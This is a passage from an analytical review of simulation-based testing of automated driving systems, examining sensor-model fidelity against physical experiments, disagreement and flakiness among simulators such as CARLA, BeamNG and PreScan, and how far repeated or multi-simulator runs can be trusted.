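The published query contains "autonomous vehicle" and "automated driving" but not the common phrase "autonomous driving". It would miss a paper that uses only this phrase, unless the paper's keywords included another of the query's terms. It may have missed the race-car study by Sagmeister and colleagues, which the survey discusses but does not count among the 235. The study's title and abstract contain none of the query's terms for self-driving vehicles, though it could also have been left out because it is a preprint. There is no obvious reason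 why omitting the phrase would favour simulation over hardware, or the reverse.

The reviewers also checked some rejections more carefully than others. In an early phase, a second person independently checked all 999 papers that the first reader had rejected as irrelevant. For the remaining 2,074 papers, the three reviewers divided the work and discussed only the uncertain cases, so 1,894 rejections had no independent check.

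Health researchers have measured the effects of this shortcut. In a randomized trial cited in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, single reviewers reading abstracts missed 13% of relevant studies on average, compared with 3% for pairs. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) found that single screening missed a median of 5%, with a range of 0% to 58%. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one investigation in which single screening changed no conclusions and another in which it changed them substantially in three of six cases.

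The later phase of the driving survey added 140 studies. If the reviewers missed 13% of the relevant papers in that phase, the survey lacks about 21. Including them would raise the share of fully simulated methods from the reported 20% to 27% if all 21 were fully simulated, or lower it to 19% if none were. The reported share is therefore fairly reliable if the reviewers missed papers at an average rate, but not if they missed them at a rate near the top of the range.

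The survey may also include studies that don't belong in it. The three reviewers jointly examined the first 91 studies they had selected and removed five as irrelevant and one as a duplicate. They discussed unclear cases among the later 140 but did not describe jointly examining all of them.

Before the main work, the reviewers independently coded the ten known studies and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. They scored 0.79, which is good, but only for those ten studies and a few of the categories, including the six components. The score does not cover the families of measurements, which the reviewers devised later and agreed on by discussion.

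Lambertenghi and colleagues add that they counted publications. Several papers may reuse one platform, and failed methods are less likely to be published, so a technique that appears in many papers isn't necessarily effective.

### Why 88% and 20% are not a trend

In the 2020 review, 23 of the 26 studies (88%) used simulation alone. In the new survey, 48 of the 235 methods (20%) were simulated throughout. The two reviews selected different kinds of paper and counted different things, so the difference between these figures doesn't show that researchers have largely moved on from simulation-only testing.

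Tahir and Alexander searched for coverage-based testing and used no search terms for simulation, reality or hardware. Lambertenghi and colleagues required a term that linked simulation with reality or referred to in-the-loop testing, then rejected papers that did not address the gap between simulation and reality. A study that measures situation coverage in CARLA without considering the physical world therefore belongs in the 2020 review but not the 2026 survey. The 2026 search was designed to find studies such as those that connect a physical car to a simulator.

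In an invented example, 880 of 1,000 papers on ADS testing (88%) use simulation alone, and the other 120 involve something physical. A search that finds all 120 physical studies but only one in 30 of the simulation-only papers returns about 149 papers, of which 29 are simulation-only. The simulation-only share appears to fall from 88% to about 20%, although nobody has changed how they test.

The definitions also differ. In the 2020 review, "simulation only" described a whole study. The figure of 48 describes only the proposed methods, so it can include a simulated method that the researchers checked against a physical vehicle, which would have counted as using both in the 2020 review. It also excludes many studies that used no hardware, such as those that combined a simulator with recorded images. The closest match in the survey is the 91 studies (39%) with no reported hardware, but this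 isn't equivalent either, because the hardware category includes embedded graphics processors, which can run software without any physical sensor or vehicle.

The older sample was also small, and many of its studies did not concern road vehicles. To find out whether practice has changed, someone would have to apply the same search and definitions to both periods. Sorting the 235 studies by year would not be enough, because it could show a trend only among researchers already interested in the reality gap.

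## Simulated cameras, lidar and radar compared with real sensors

In the 2026 survey, more research addressed perception than any other part of the reality gap. To test an ADS in simulation, engineers must supply the data that its cameras, lidar and radar would have recorded. The most direct way to check that data is to stage a scene with physical cars, rebuild it in a simulator, and run the same perception software on both. Several detailed experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2023, so their results describe older simulators and detectors. The experiments also measured only what the software detected, not whether a car would have passed a driving test.

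### How a simulator produces sensor data

A driving simulator contains a 3D model of the street, including the shapes and surface materials of objects. To simulate a camera, it calculates how much light of each colour reaches each pixel. NVIDIA, which makes driving simulators, divides the rest of a simulated camera into the lens, the image sensor and the processing that turns raw readings into a picture. A physical lens makes straight lines look curved and scatters bright light into flare. The image sensor collects light for a fraction of a second, which blurs fast objects, adds grain in the dark and turns headlights into white patches. The processing takes time to adjust the exposure, so the picture may be too bright for a moment after the car leaves a tunnel. A simple simulator leaves out most of these effects and produces a clean, evenly exposed image.

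Simulated surfaces may also be too uniform. AutoSens' *Measuring Trust* notes that industrial simulations often use simplified road materials, whereas real road surfaces and markings change with lighting, wetness, ageing and fading.

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. The simulator draws a straight line for each pulse and records a point at the first surface it hits. A real lidar misplaces points by a few centimetres. It also misses some points, because dark tyres reflect little light and surfaces at a shallow angle reflect most of it away from the sensor. A pulse can also produce several echoes, for example from a cloud of spray and from the car behind it.

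A radar measures the distance and direction of objects that reflect its radio waves, and how fast they are approaching or receding. It returns far fewer points than lidar, and the points vary randomly from scan to scan. A ray-based simulator traces the waves to each object, calculates each reflection's strength relative to the background noise, and keeps the reflections above a threshold. NVIDIA uses a threshold that rises and falls with the simulated noise to keep the rate of false detections constant. Simple models leave out multipath, in which waves bounce off a guardrail or another car on the way. A real radar puts these longer echoes in the wrong place, where a ghost vehicle may appear.

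A better model of the street does not reproduce dirt and water on the sensor itself. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes tests with a machine that produces repeatable spray. A thin film of water on a lidar without a rotating housing removed 96% of its measurable points, while the spray did not affect the radar.

### Camera tests in daylight, darkness and fog

*Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Reway, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) compares a physical street scene with a simulated copy. The team marked out a two-lane street in an indoor test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, and placed a dummy cyclist in front of the test car and a dummy car in the oncoming lane. They lit the hall at 470 lux for day and 13 lux for night, and used a fog machine to cut visibility to 20 metres. They then rebuilt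 the scene in CarMaker, a commercial simulator, with a virtual camera at the same position and angle as the real one.

In both versions, a neural network classified each pixel of the images as free road or occupied. Reway and colleagues measured what share of the free-road pixels and what share of the occupied pixels it classified correctly. The table gives the difference between the simulated and physical scores as a percentage of the physical score.

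| | Day | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free road recognized | 5.9% | 8.6% | 335% |
| Occupied area recognized | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.6% |

The two rows give opposite impressions of the fog model. In fog the network marked very little road as free, so it was right about almost every occupied pixel whether or not the simulated fog was realistic. A tester who looked only at the second row would conclude that fog was the best simulated of the three conditions.

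The direction of the 335% error is also unclear. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so the simulated score should be more than four times the physical one. But Reway and colleagues attribute the error to the network finding no free road in some simulated frames, which would make the simulated score lower. The simulated fog could therefore have been too easy, which risks false confidence, or too hard, which risks false alarms.

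They considered the day and night results close enough for testing, but the example images make this doubtful for the cyclist. By day, the network recognized both the cyclist and the bicycle in the hall, but in the simulator it missed the cyclist and reported a nonexistent vehicle. At night, it marked the physical dummy as an obstacle but missed the simulated cyclist completely. The cyclist was directly in front of the car, so an ADS relying on this network might brake in the hall and drive on in the simulator, even though the overall scores differed by only 8.6%.

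The "day" scene was also only about as bright as an office, with no low sun or hard shadows. *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap* (Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to rain, a second simulator and a mass-produced object detector.

In later work, Reway ran matched tests by day, at night and in rain, both on a proving ground and in a laboratory setup that fed simulated scenes to cameras and radars. Results were mostly worse in simulation, which suggests that simulation is more likely to raise false alarms than to miss real problems. Reway concluded that daytime tests could justifiably move to simulation, but that bad-weather tests still need physical drives until the weather models improve.

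### Lidar data from a racetrack

Simulated lidar can make detection too easy. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, used recordings from driverless race cars at a 2022 competition in Las Vegas. They replayed the cars' satellite-based positions in a simulator to produce a simulated lidar scan matching each physical one. They then trained the PointRCNN detector on either the physical or the simulated scans and tested it on both.

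The detector was scored by average precision, which reaches 100% only if the detector finds every car and reports no cars that aren't there. A detection counted as correct if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 70%.

| Training data | Score on physical scans | Score on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| Simulated | 38.2% | 96.8% |

Huch and colleagues emphasize the first column, where switching to simulated training data lowered the detector's score by almost 14 percentage points. That drop matters to someone who trains a detector in a simulator. The first row matters more to a team validating a finished ADS, which usually has a detector trained on physical data and wants to know how well a simulated test predicts the detector's performance. In that row, the simulated test gave a score more than 10 points too high.

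The likely reason is that the simulated scans were denser and less noisy, especially far away. When Huch and colleagues trained and tested on physical scans, the score fell from 90% for cars within 33 metres to 16% for cars 67 to 100 metres away. When they used simulated scans for both, it fell only from 99.9% to 89.5%. In a simulated test, an ADS could therefore detect a distant car in time to brake when it would not with a physical lidar.

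Errors in the labels explain part of this difference. Huch and colleagues generated the "true" boxes for the physical scans from satellite positions that were not synchronized with the lidar, and one box was about 0.8 metres out of place. The detector could lose points for disagreeing with wrong labels, which were more common at long range. The simulated tests may therefore have overestimated the detector's ability by less than 10 points.

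Two simple corrections to the simulated scans had opposite effects. Adding random errors of about 2 centimetres to the simulated distances raised the score of a simulation-trained detector on physical scans from 38.2% to 41.6%. Deleting 20% of the simulated points slightly lowered the score. The deletions were random, whereas a physical lidar loses points mostly on particular surfaces such as tyres.

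### Spray behind other vehicles

Road spray is a common hazard, but many simulators omit it. *Simulating Road Spray Effects in Automotive Lidar Sensor Models* (Linnhoff, Scheuble and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that wet roads occur up to 100 times a year, versus 12 times for dense fog and 5 for heavy rain. Lidar software often mistakes spray for a vehicle, and a car that brakes for it may be hit from behind.

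Linnhoff and colleagues measured spray on an airfield in Darmstadt, Germany. They watered the surface and drove a compact car and a large van over it at 50 to 130 km/h, at three levels of wetness. More than 84% of the spray points in one of their scans lay in distinct clusters, so they based their model on clusters instead of individual droplets. The model works in four steps:

1. It removes some of the points on the road, because a wet surface reflects laser light away from the sensor.
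2. It places spheres of spray behind each moving vehicle, with more of them at higher speeds and on wetter roads.
3. It moves the spheres with the vehicle and the wind, and gradually dissolves them.
4. For each laser beam that crosses a sphere, it may add a false point, and it weakens the light returning from anything behind.

The researchers checked the model against measurements they had not used to set it up. The number of false points mostly fell within the measured range but was noticeably too low at 100 and 110 km/h on a fully wet road. The simulated spray also blocked too little light between about 80 and 110 km/h. Both errors make the spray easier for an ADS to handle at speeds typical of lorries and cars on a motorway, which could produce false confidence.

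They then added simulated spray to the training data of two detectors and tested them on 1,463 lidar scans of real spray. On roads wet from rain, the average precision of one detector, PV-RCNN, rose from 58.0% to 75.4%. The other, Voxel-RCNN, improved by less than one point. Training PV-RCNN with simulated fog instead of spray lowered its score to 43.3%.

These results show that the simulated spray is useful for training, at least for PV-RCNN. But the scores all come from physical test data. Finding out whether tests with simulated spray give correct results would also require running the same detector on simulated copies of those scans and checking whether it makes the same mistakes. Linnhoff and colleagues list several further omissions, including the way one vehicle disturbs another's spray, objects with very dark or mirror-like surfaces, and any echo after the strongest one.

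### Why better similarity scores can mislead

Researchers often judge a simulated sensor by how closely its output resembles a real sensor's recording. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) shows how much the result depends on what they compare. Ngo and colleagues drove cars on a proving ground and reproduced the drives with three radar models. The ideal model spread points evenly along each car's outline, the learned model drew points from patterns in earlier measurements, and the ray-traced model followed simulated radio waves through a copy of the site in CARLA.

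Ngo and colleagues compared the points themselves with the physical ones. They also fed both sets into tracking software, which estimates where each vehicle is and what space it occupies. These were some of the scores when one car drove a figure of eight in front of the radar:

| Comparison with physical radar | Ideal | Learned | Ray-traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between radar points (lower is better) | 0.381 | **0.051** | 0.152 |
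| Overlap of the tracked vehicle outlines (higher is better) | **0.545** | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Error in the tracked forward position (lower is better) | 0.292 | 0.287 | **0.231** |

Each model scored best on one measure. The ideal model had by far the least realistic points but the best vehicle outlines. Ngo and colleagues combined all their measures into one score with equal weights, but they acknowledge that the right weights depend on the purpose. For example, an emergency braking test depends more on the distance to the car ahead than on its outline.

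The ranking also changed with the traffic. The ray-traced model came closest overall in almost every scenario, but the learned model did best when several cars crossed in front of the radar. All three models did worse with several vehicles than with one, probably because they left out effects such as multipath. In a thesis with Volvo Cars, Wikman and Nilsen (2025) compared radar models with physical runs of standard Euro NCAP safety tests.

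The racetrack experiment contains a similar mismatch for lidar. Huch and colleagues calculated the Chamfer distance, which measures how far points in one scan lie from their nearest neighbours in the other. Deleting points at random reduced this distance about eight times as much as adding noise did, although only adding noise helped the detector. They attribute this to the measure's sensitivity to stray points, which deletion makes less frequent. A second measure, the earth mover's distance, ranked adding noise above deletion, consistent with the detector's results.

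Camera metrics can mislead partly because an average over all pixels gives small objects little weight. In an image of 1280 by 704 pixels, a distant cyclist 30 pixels wide and 60 high takes up 0.2% of the picture, so correcting the colour of the sky could improve the average far more than correcting the cyclist. More sophisticated metrics compare patterns instead of pixels, but the 2024 study of image-quality metrics still found no consistent link between them and how the automated driving system (ADS) drove. Lambertenghi and colleagues used 12 camera and 3 lidar metrics in their 2025 robot-car experiment, but they had to measure the driving separately.

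### Image translation, reconstructed streets and generated worlds

Newer methods learn what the world looks like from recordings, so engineers don't have to model every lens and surface by hand. These methods differ in how much of the scene they generate rather than reconstruct, and in what researchers have used to check them.

Image translation restyles a simulated image to look like a photograph. In CycleGAN, a common method, one neural network translates the image while another is trained to distinguish the results from photographs. A third network translates the image back, and the training penalizes differences from the original, which helps to preserve the layout. But the method favours typical-looking images, so it may smooth away an odd texture or faint outline that would have made the ADS fail. Researchers have compared translated images with photographs, and have compared how driving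 software responds to each. The feature comparison in *Quantifying Fidelity* went further, but even matching features don't establish that a simulated test would give the same verdict as a road test.

Neural rendering reconstructs a real street from recordings. One type, the neural radiance field, uses a network to predict the colour and density at each point in space, then calculates the view from a new position. Another type, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *DriveEnv-NeRF*, used a radiance field to forecast how well a driving agent would perform at a particular real site.

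AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, uses reconstruction on a larger scale. It launched with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five hours of driving. The driving software controls a virtual car in these scenes, and the simulator renders a new view after each movement. NVIDIA says that adding AlpaSim runs to physical test data reduced the variance of key real-world measurements by up to 83%. This requires simulated and physical results to be somewhat correlated, but it doesn't show how often they give the same verdict on an individual test.

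*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a variant that needs less computation, in which views around the positions the car may reach are rendered in advance. It used a sixth as many simulated interactions as a conventional simulation, and the two methods' scores for 83 planners correlated strongly. Because the reference was also a simulator, any error common to both would not have affected the correlation.

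A generative world model generates more of the scene. It predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and from the car's steering and speed. Waymo (2026) introduced such a model in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the time of day or the traffic, partly by typing instructions. Waymo's examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado and an elephant in the road.

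Waymo calls the results highly realistic, but its announcement gives no measurements. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes the lack of benchmark results or independent evaluations. A check would be particularly useful for the lidar, because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video and Waymo trained its version further to turn what it had learned into the output of Waymo's own lidar. Waymo could compare generated and recorded scans of rain or roadworks, which its cars encounter regularly, though probably nobody has a matching scan of an elephant.

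NVIDIA published more evidence in 2026 for OmniDreams, a generative model that can replace the reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim. The company trained it on 21,000 hours of driving and tested it on 1,000 recorded clips held out from training. It measured the realism of the generated video and ran separate vehicle and lane detectors on it. The final real-time version did better on both than a slower offline version, but slightly worse on frame-to-frame consistency.

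NVIDIA then tested four driving systems in 501 scenes, using both OmniDreams and the reconstruction method, NuRec. Both simulators ranked the four in the same order. This is encouraging, but three of the systems were the same driving model with four, two and one cameras, and most engineers would have guessed their order. A ranking also doesn't show which systems would pass. If one simulator produces twice as many collisions as another for every system, the rankings will be the same, but many pass/fail results will differ. This experiment also did not compare OmniDreams with physical drives.

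### When the car leaves the recorded path

NVIDIA justifies the comparison by describing NuRec as a strong stand-in for the recording near the original path, but says that reconstructions degrade farther from it. Waymo likewise says that Gaussian splats break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the recording lacks the necessary views.

If a car drives straight down a street at 10 metres per second while its camera takes 10 images a second, the images are 1 metre apart. Researchers can remove one image, reconstruct the street from the rest and compare the result with the missing image. The reconstruction could pass this check easily because the camera also recorded views a metre ahead and a metre behind. But an ADS that changes lanes to avoid a cyclist moves about 3.5 metres to the side, where the camera recorded no images, so the check does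 not test the views from there.

From a viewpoint that differs from the recorded one, the ADS might see behind a parked van, where the recording captured nothing. A reconstruction may show a smear or a hole there, and the ADS may brake for it. A generative model would fill the space with something plausible, such as an empty pavement. If a child was actually standing there, the generated picture would look better than the reconstruction but be more dangerous as evidence, because it would hide the gap in the recording. Waymo suggests using its model to test whether a car that gave way could safely have driven more confidently, but the result may depend on the parts of the scene that the model invented.

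This affects tests much more when the ADS swerves or takes a different turn than when it stays close to the recorded route, where researchers can check the simulated views against the recording. A team could check the sideways views by driving two camera cars in adjacent lanes, reconstructing the street from one recording and comparing the result with the other. The team would also have to run the ADS on both sets of images to test how the car reacts to the differences.

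### Which coverage cells remain in doubt

*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) defines a simulation model's validity domain as the conditions under which the model is accurate enough for its purpose. Testers can apply this idea to the 360-cell grid of road types, weather, light and road users by reporting, alongside coverage, the number of cells in which someone has checked the sensor model.

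For cameras, that number is small. The best-supported condition is dry daylight, which accounts for 30 of the 360 cells, and the 2020 free-road experiment tested only one of those cells, a city street with a cyclist. The 30 dry night cells are less certain, since the network missed the simulated cyclist in the dark. The 30 dry dusk cells have other problems, such as glare from a low sun, which neither an evenly lit hall nor a night scene reproduces.

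The other 270 cells involve rain, fog or snow. The fog finding is a specific reason to distrust test results that rely on simulated cameras in the 90 fog cells. In the 90 rain cells, simulated lidar is least trustworthy on fast roads, where the spray model was too mild. None of the matched experiments by Reway, Huch, Linnhoff, Ngo and their colleagues tested snow, and there is no published physical counterpart to Waymo's generated snow scenes.

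Simulation is doubtful in different cells for radar than for lidar. Spray hardly affects radar, so simulation may be more trustworthy for radar than for lidar in some rain cells. But simulated radar is doubtful at a dry junction with several crossing cars, even at midday, because of multipath.

The grid does not include materials. A simulated street with fresh lane markings counts towards the same cell as one with worn markings, though a camera may detect only the fresh ones. Adding this distinction would double the grid to 720 cells, and coverage would fall from 100% to 50% for a team that had simulated only fresh markings.

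## Simulators that disagree with each other and with themselves

Checking a simulated camera or lidar against a real one requires staging a physical scene, which is slow and expensive. Running the same test in a second simulator, or twice in the same one, is much cheaper. Neither check can prove that a simulator is right, but if the test passes in one run and fails in another, that is a clear warning that the result may be wrong. Researchers have found so many of these disagreements that one run in one simulator is weak evidence about a car.

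### One warning system in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested PeVi, an industrial pedestrian-warning system, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PeVi monitors an area in front of the car and warns the driver about pedestrians at risk there. It doesn't brake, so a test can pass even if the car hits the pedestrian, as long as PeVi detected them.

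The researchers kept the scene simple so that the two versions would match closely. A car drove along a straight street while one pedestrian crossed from the right. Only the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position changed between tests. A genetic algorithm searched for dangerous combinations by keeping the tests with the closest encounters, then mixing and altering them to make new ones. In each simulator, 40 searches produced 400 tests, all collisions or near misses. PeVi missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan tests and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC tests.

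Those totals are almost equal, but the individual tests often gave different results when Borg and colleagues ran each set in the other simulator.

| Simulator used for the search | Original verdict | Tests | Failed in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | fail | 229 | 78 |
| PreScan | pass | 171 | 38 |
| Pro-SiVIC | fail | 236 | 212 |
| Pro-SiVIC | pass | 164 | 0 |

The two simulators' verdicts matched for 94% of the tests found in Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those found in PreScan. A team that ran only the Pro-SiVIC tests would have thought the simulators were nearly interchangeable.

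Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. Differences in both simulated movement and sensor models therefore mattered.

The apparent causes of failure also differed between the simulators. Most PreScan failures occurred above 68 km/h, whereas most Pro-SiVIC failures depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only consistent finding was that PeVi failed in every test at 72 km/h or more.

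Borg and colleagues ran no physical tests, so nobody knows which simulator was closer to reality. The two simulators disagreed in 189 of the 400 PreScan tests. Assuming that a physical test would have had a definite result, one simulator was wrong in each of those 189 tests, so one of the two must have been wrong in at least 95, or nearly a quarter of the 400. The error rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because the search had picked tests near the limit, where small differences matter most. The exact percentages are also out of date, since the simulator versions are from 2018 and 2019.

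### Different verdicts from the same simulator

A test is flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others with no change to the test or the software. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this happens in five setups. They ran each test ten times, using 1,000 random tests per setup, except in the slow Transfuser setup, where they used 100. They fixed the random settings they could control and made the simulator wait for the driving software at each step. The table gives the share of tests that were flaky.

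| Simulator and driving software | Stay in lane | Avoid other vehicles | Avoid fixed objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver in a town | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver alone on a one-lane road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

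The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driving software, so the rate depends heavily on the test. On an empty road, a slight change in timing has little effect. The rate also depends on the driving software. Transfuser is a single end-to-end network, while Pylot combines several networks with a conventional controller, which Amini and colleagues think corrects some of the errors caused by small differences between images.

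The researchers watched recordings of 40 flaky tests. Only one broke the laws of physics, when the street vanished beneath the car. Eleven showed unstable behaviour, such as a car turning in circles. The other 28 looked like ordinary driving, so testers can't eliminate flakiness by throwing out runs that look broken. These 28 included cars that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

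*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) suggests several reasons why repeating a test in the same simulator can give different results. A simulator does many jobs at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Adding the same decimal numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Some programs use the computer's clock instead of simulated time, so a slower machine can change the result. Game engines may also give up exact repetition for faster graphics. If these effects shift another car's position even slightly, the self-driving car may make a different decision at a junction. In one of the paper's scenarios, the car crossed a four-way stop safely in some runs and got stuck or crashed in others.

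One study ran 128 scenarios from a public CARLA benchmark ten times each, and 40 (31%) gave inconsistent results. But it counted a scenario as inconsistent if the number of violations changed at all between runs, so a car that ran one red light in one run and two in another was inconsistent even though it failed both times. In the most variable scenario, a bug made the car drive through a barrier in every run, while the number of collisions varied from zero to five. The study also used an old version of CARLA, and CARLA's developers say that later versions are more repeatable.

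MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave consistent results in all 200 scenarios. These results aren't directly comparable with CARLA's, because the MetaDrive scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and used different driving software. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a simulator can give the same wrong result every time.

Amini's rates are several years old, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still lists game-engine physics, rendering and simultaneous tasks as sources of variation in common simulators. Some researchers remove unstable tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes discarding the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky. This makes the dataset tidier, but it may remove the situations in which the car is close to failing.

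### How much repetition helps

Suppose a grid has 1,000 cells, and each verdict has an independent 10% chance of flipping from what the simulator would usually give. One run per cell produces about 100 wrong verdicts. If testers run each cell three times and take the majority, the verdict is wrong only when two or three runs flip:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That leaves about 28 wrong verdicts.

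Suppose the simulator also does not simulate spray, which makes its usual verdict wrong in 80 of the cells. The last column shows the expected number of wrong verdicts from both causes.

| Runs per cell | Total runs | Wrong from random flips alone | Wrong with the missing spray as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 164 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 28 | 104 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 9 | 87 |
| Very many | – | 0 | 80 |

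More runs remove the random errors, but the 80 modelling errors remain.

Assuming a 10% flip rate in every cell is pessimistic for most setups. That rate would give mixed verdicts in about 65% of tests over ten runs, which is close to BeamNG's 66.9% for lane-keeping but about ten times Pylot's rate for avoiding vehicles. In practice, flips occur mostly in a smaller number of harder tests.

In those tests, a majority vote can hide a real danger, because it would pass a car that crashes in two runs out of ten. In 66 of the 1,000 tests with Pylot, the car came too close to another vehicle in at least one of ten runs, while running each test once found only 19 failures. Since 64 tests passed in some runs and failed in others, hardly any can have failed every time.

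Whether to ignore those two crashes depends on their cause. If a simulator bug caused them, the majority verdict is the better one. If they came from a few centimetres' difference in another car's position, they are evidence about the ADS, because physical traffic will vary at least as much. Reporting "failed 2 of 10" instead of "passed" keeps that evidence.

Amini and colleagues report even larger gains from rerunning tests with CARLA's autopilot, but these are hard to reconcile with their other results. For avoiding vehicles, the number of failing tests rose from 0 to 645, although only 66 tests were flaky. The Pylot figures are more consistent. The team also trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests were worth repeating. Using them cut the Pylot simulations from 10,000 to 3,631, but the failures found were less severe than those found by running every test ten times.

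### Digital siblings and MultiSim

Repeating a test can't correct a simulator's modelling error, but a second simulator with different physics might expose it. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) paired BeamNG with a simulator from the education company Udacity and called them "digital siblings". They generated winding roads in each simulator, ran every road in both, and grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the two failure rates. If the car left its lane on 80% of the roads in one simulator and 50% in the other, the group's combined score was 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

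The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks, each trained once on plain simulated images and once on images translated to look like photographs. In four of these six cases, the combined score correlated better with the reference than either simulator alone did. The best correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for the separate simulators. But some of the gains were very small, and in one case the combination did worse than both.

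The reference was also a simulator, a virtual copy of a 1:16-scale Donkey Car. Earlier work had found that networks steered the physical and virtual cars similarly, which is some evidence that the copy is accurate but doesn't show that the two cars would leave the lane on the same roads.

Multiplying the rates also means that if either simulator shows no failures, the score is zero, however often the car fails in the other. This is sensible when a team has time for only a few physical tests and wants to avoid false alarms. It is a poor rule for declaring a cell safe, because one simulator can miss real failures that the other correctly shows. Even two perfect simulators that both showed a 50% failure rate would give a score of 25%.

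*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, which runs each new road in two simulators during the search itself. It favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane's centre in both, by similar distances. The team then reran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator and called a failure valid only if it occurred every time.

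On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. The comparison with single-simulator searches is somewhat uneven, because their failures had to recur in all ten reruns across two other simulators to count as valid. The best pair of simulators depended on the network being tested, so a team with a new ADS would not know in advance which pair to choose. BeamNG with Donkey Car's simulator reached 99% for one lane-keeping network but only 25% for another, while BeamNG with Udacity reached 80% for that second network.

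A failure is "valid" here if it also occurs in the third simulator. Sorokin and colleagues assume such failures are real defects but did not test a physical car. They also reran only failures, so even a 99% validity rate does not measure false confidence.

A follow-up, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, November 2026), paired a fast, simple simulator with a slower, more detailed one to save computing time. It ran a sample of tests in both and trained a classifier to predict when their verdicts would match. The fast simulator then ran the tests with a predicted match, and the detailed one ran the rest. SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs.

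SimFusion treats the detailed simulator's result as correct. In two of the three driving scenarios, that simulator was CARLA, where other researchers have found many flaky tests. SimFusion is a good way to find failures in CARLA faster, but those failures may not occur on a real road.

### When two simulators make the same mistake

Borg and colleagues argue that if a system's performance doesn't carry over to another simulator, it would be "overly optimistic" to expect it to carry over to the real world. This is a good reason to take disagreement between simulators seriously. Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, though, because the simulators may share an error.

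Suppose each of two simulators gives the wrong verdict in 100 of 1,000 cells. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 10 cells. They agree in about 820 cells, and about 1.2% of those shared verdicts are wrong.

Now suppose neither simulator models spray, and this causes the same 50 errors in both. Each also has another 50 errors, spread independently over the remaining cells. The simulators now agree in about 905 cells, but about 53 (5.8%) of these shared verdicts are wrong. Agreement has risen from 82% to 91%, but the shared verdicts are almost five times as likely to be wrong.

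Driving simulators share assumptions. In the MultiSim experiments, all three showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, because the researchers had matched the scenery to make the results comparable. Two of the three ran on the Unity game engine and treated the car as a rigid body. The lane-keeping networks had also been trained on images from all three. Agreement between the simulators may show that a network is weak on sharp bends, but it can't show how rain would affect the camera's images.

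A second simulator is most useful when its sensor and vehicle models come from different sources than the first simulator's, and when testers check what both leave out. Physical tests should include some coverage cells where the simulators agree, since shared errors would otherwise stay hidden. Statistical methods can then use the physical results to correct the simulated ones.

### One run in each of 360 cells

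A team can report 100% coverage after running one simulator once in each cell of the 360-cell grid. By the zero-failure reasoning used earlier for mileage, however, one pass in a cell rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. Ten passes in a row rule out rates above 26%. Both limits apply only to repeated runs of the same simulated test, so they don't account for modelling errors or for other kinds of rain in a "rain" cell.

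At Pylot's average of 5.6 minutes per run, one pass through the grid takes about 34 hours on one computer, so running every cell ten times would take two weeks. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest first running at least 30 scenarios ten times each to find out how flaky the setup is. The team could then run every cell three times and add more runs where the verdicts differ or the car barely passes. This would still miss some problems, because a car that fails one run in five has a 51% chance of passing all three.

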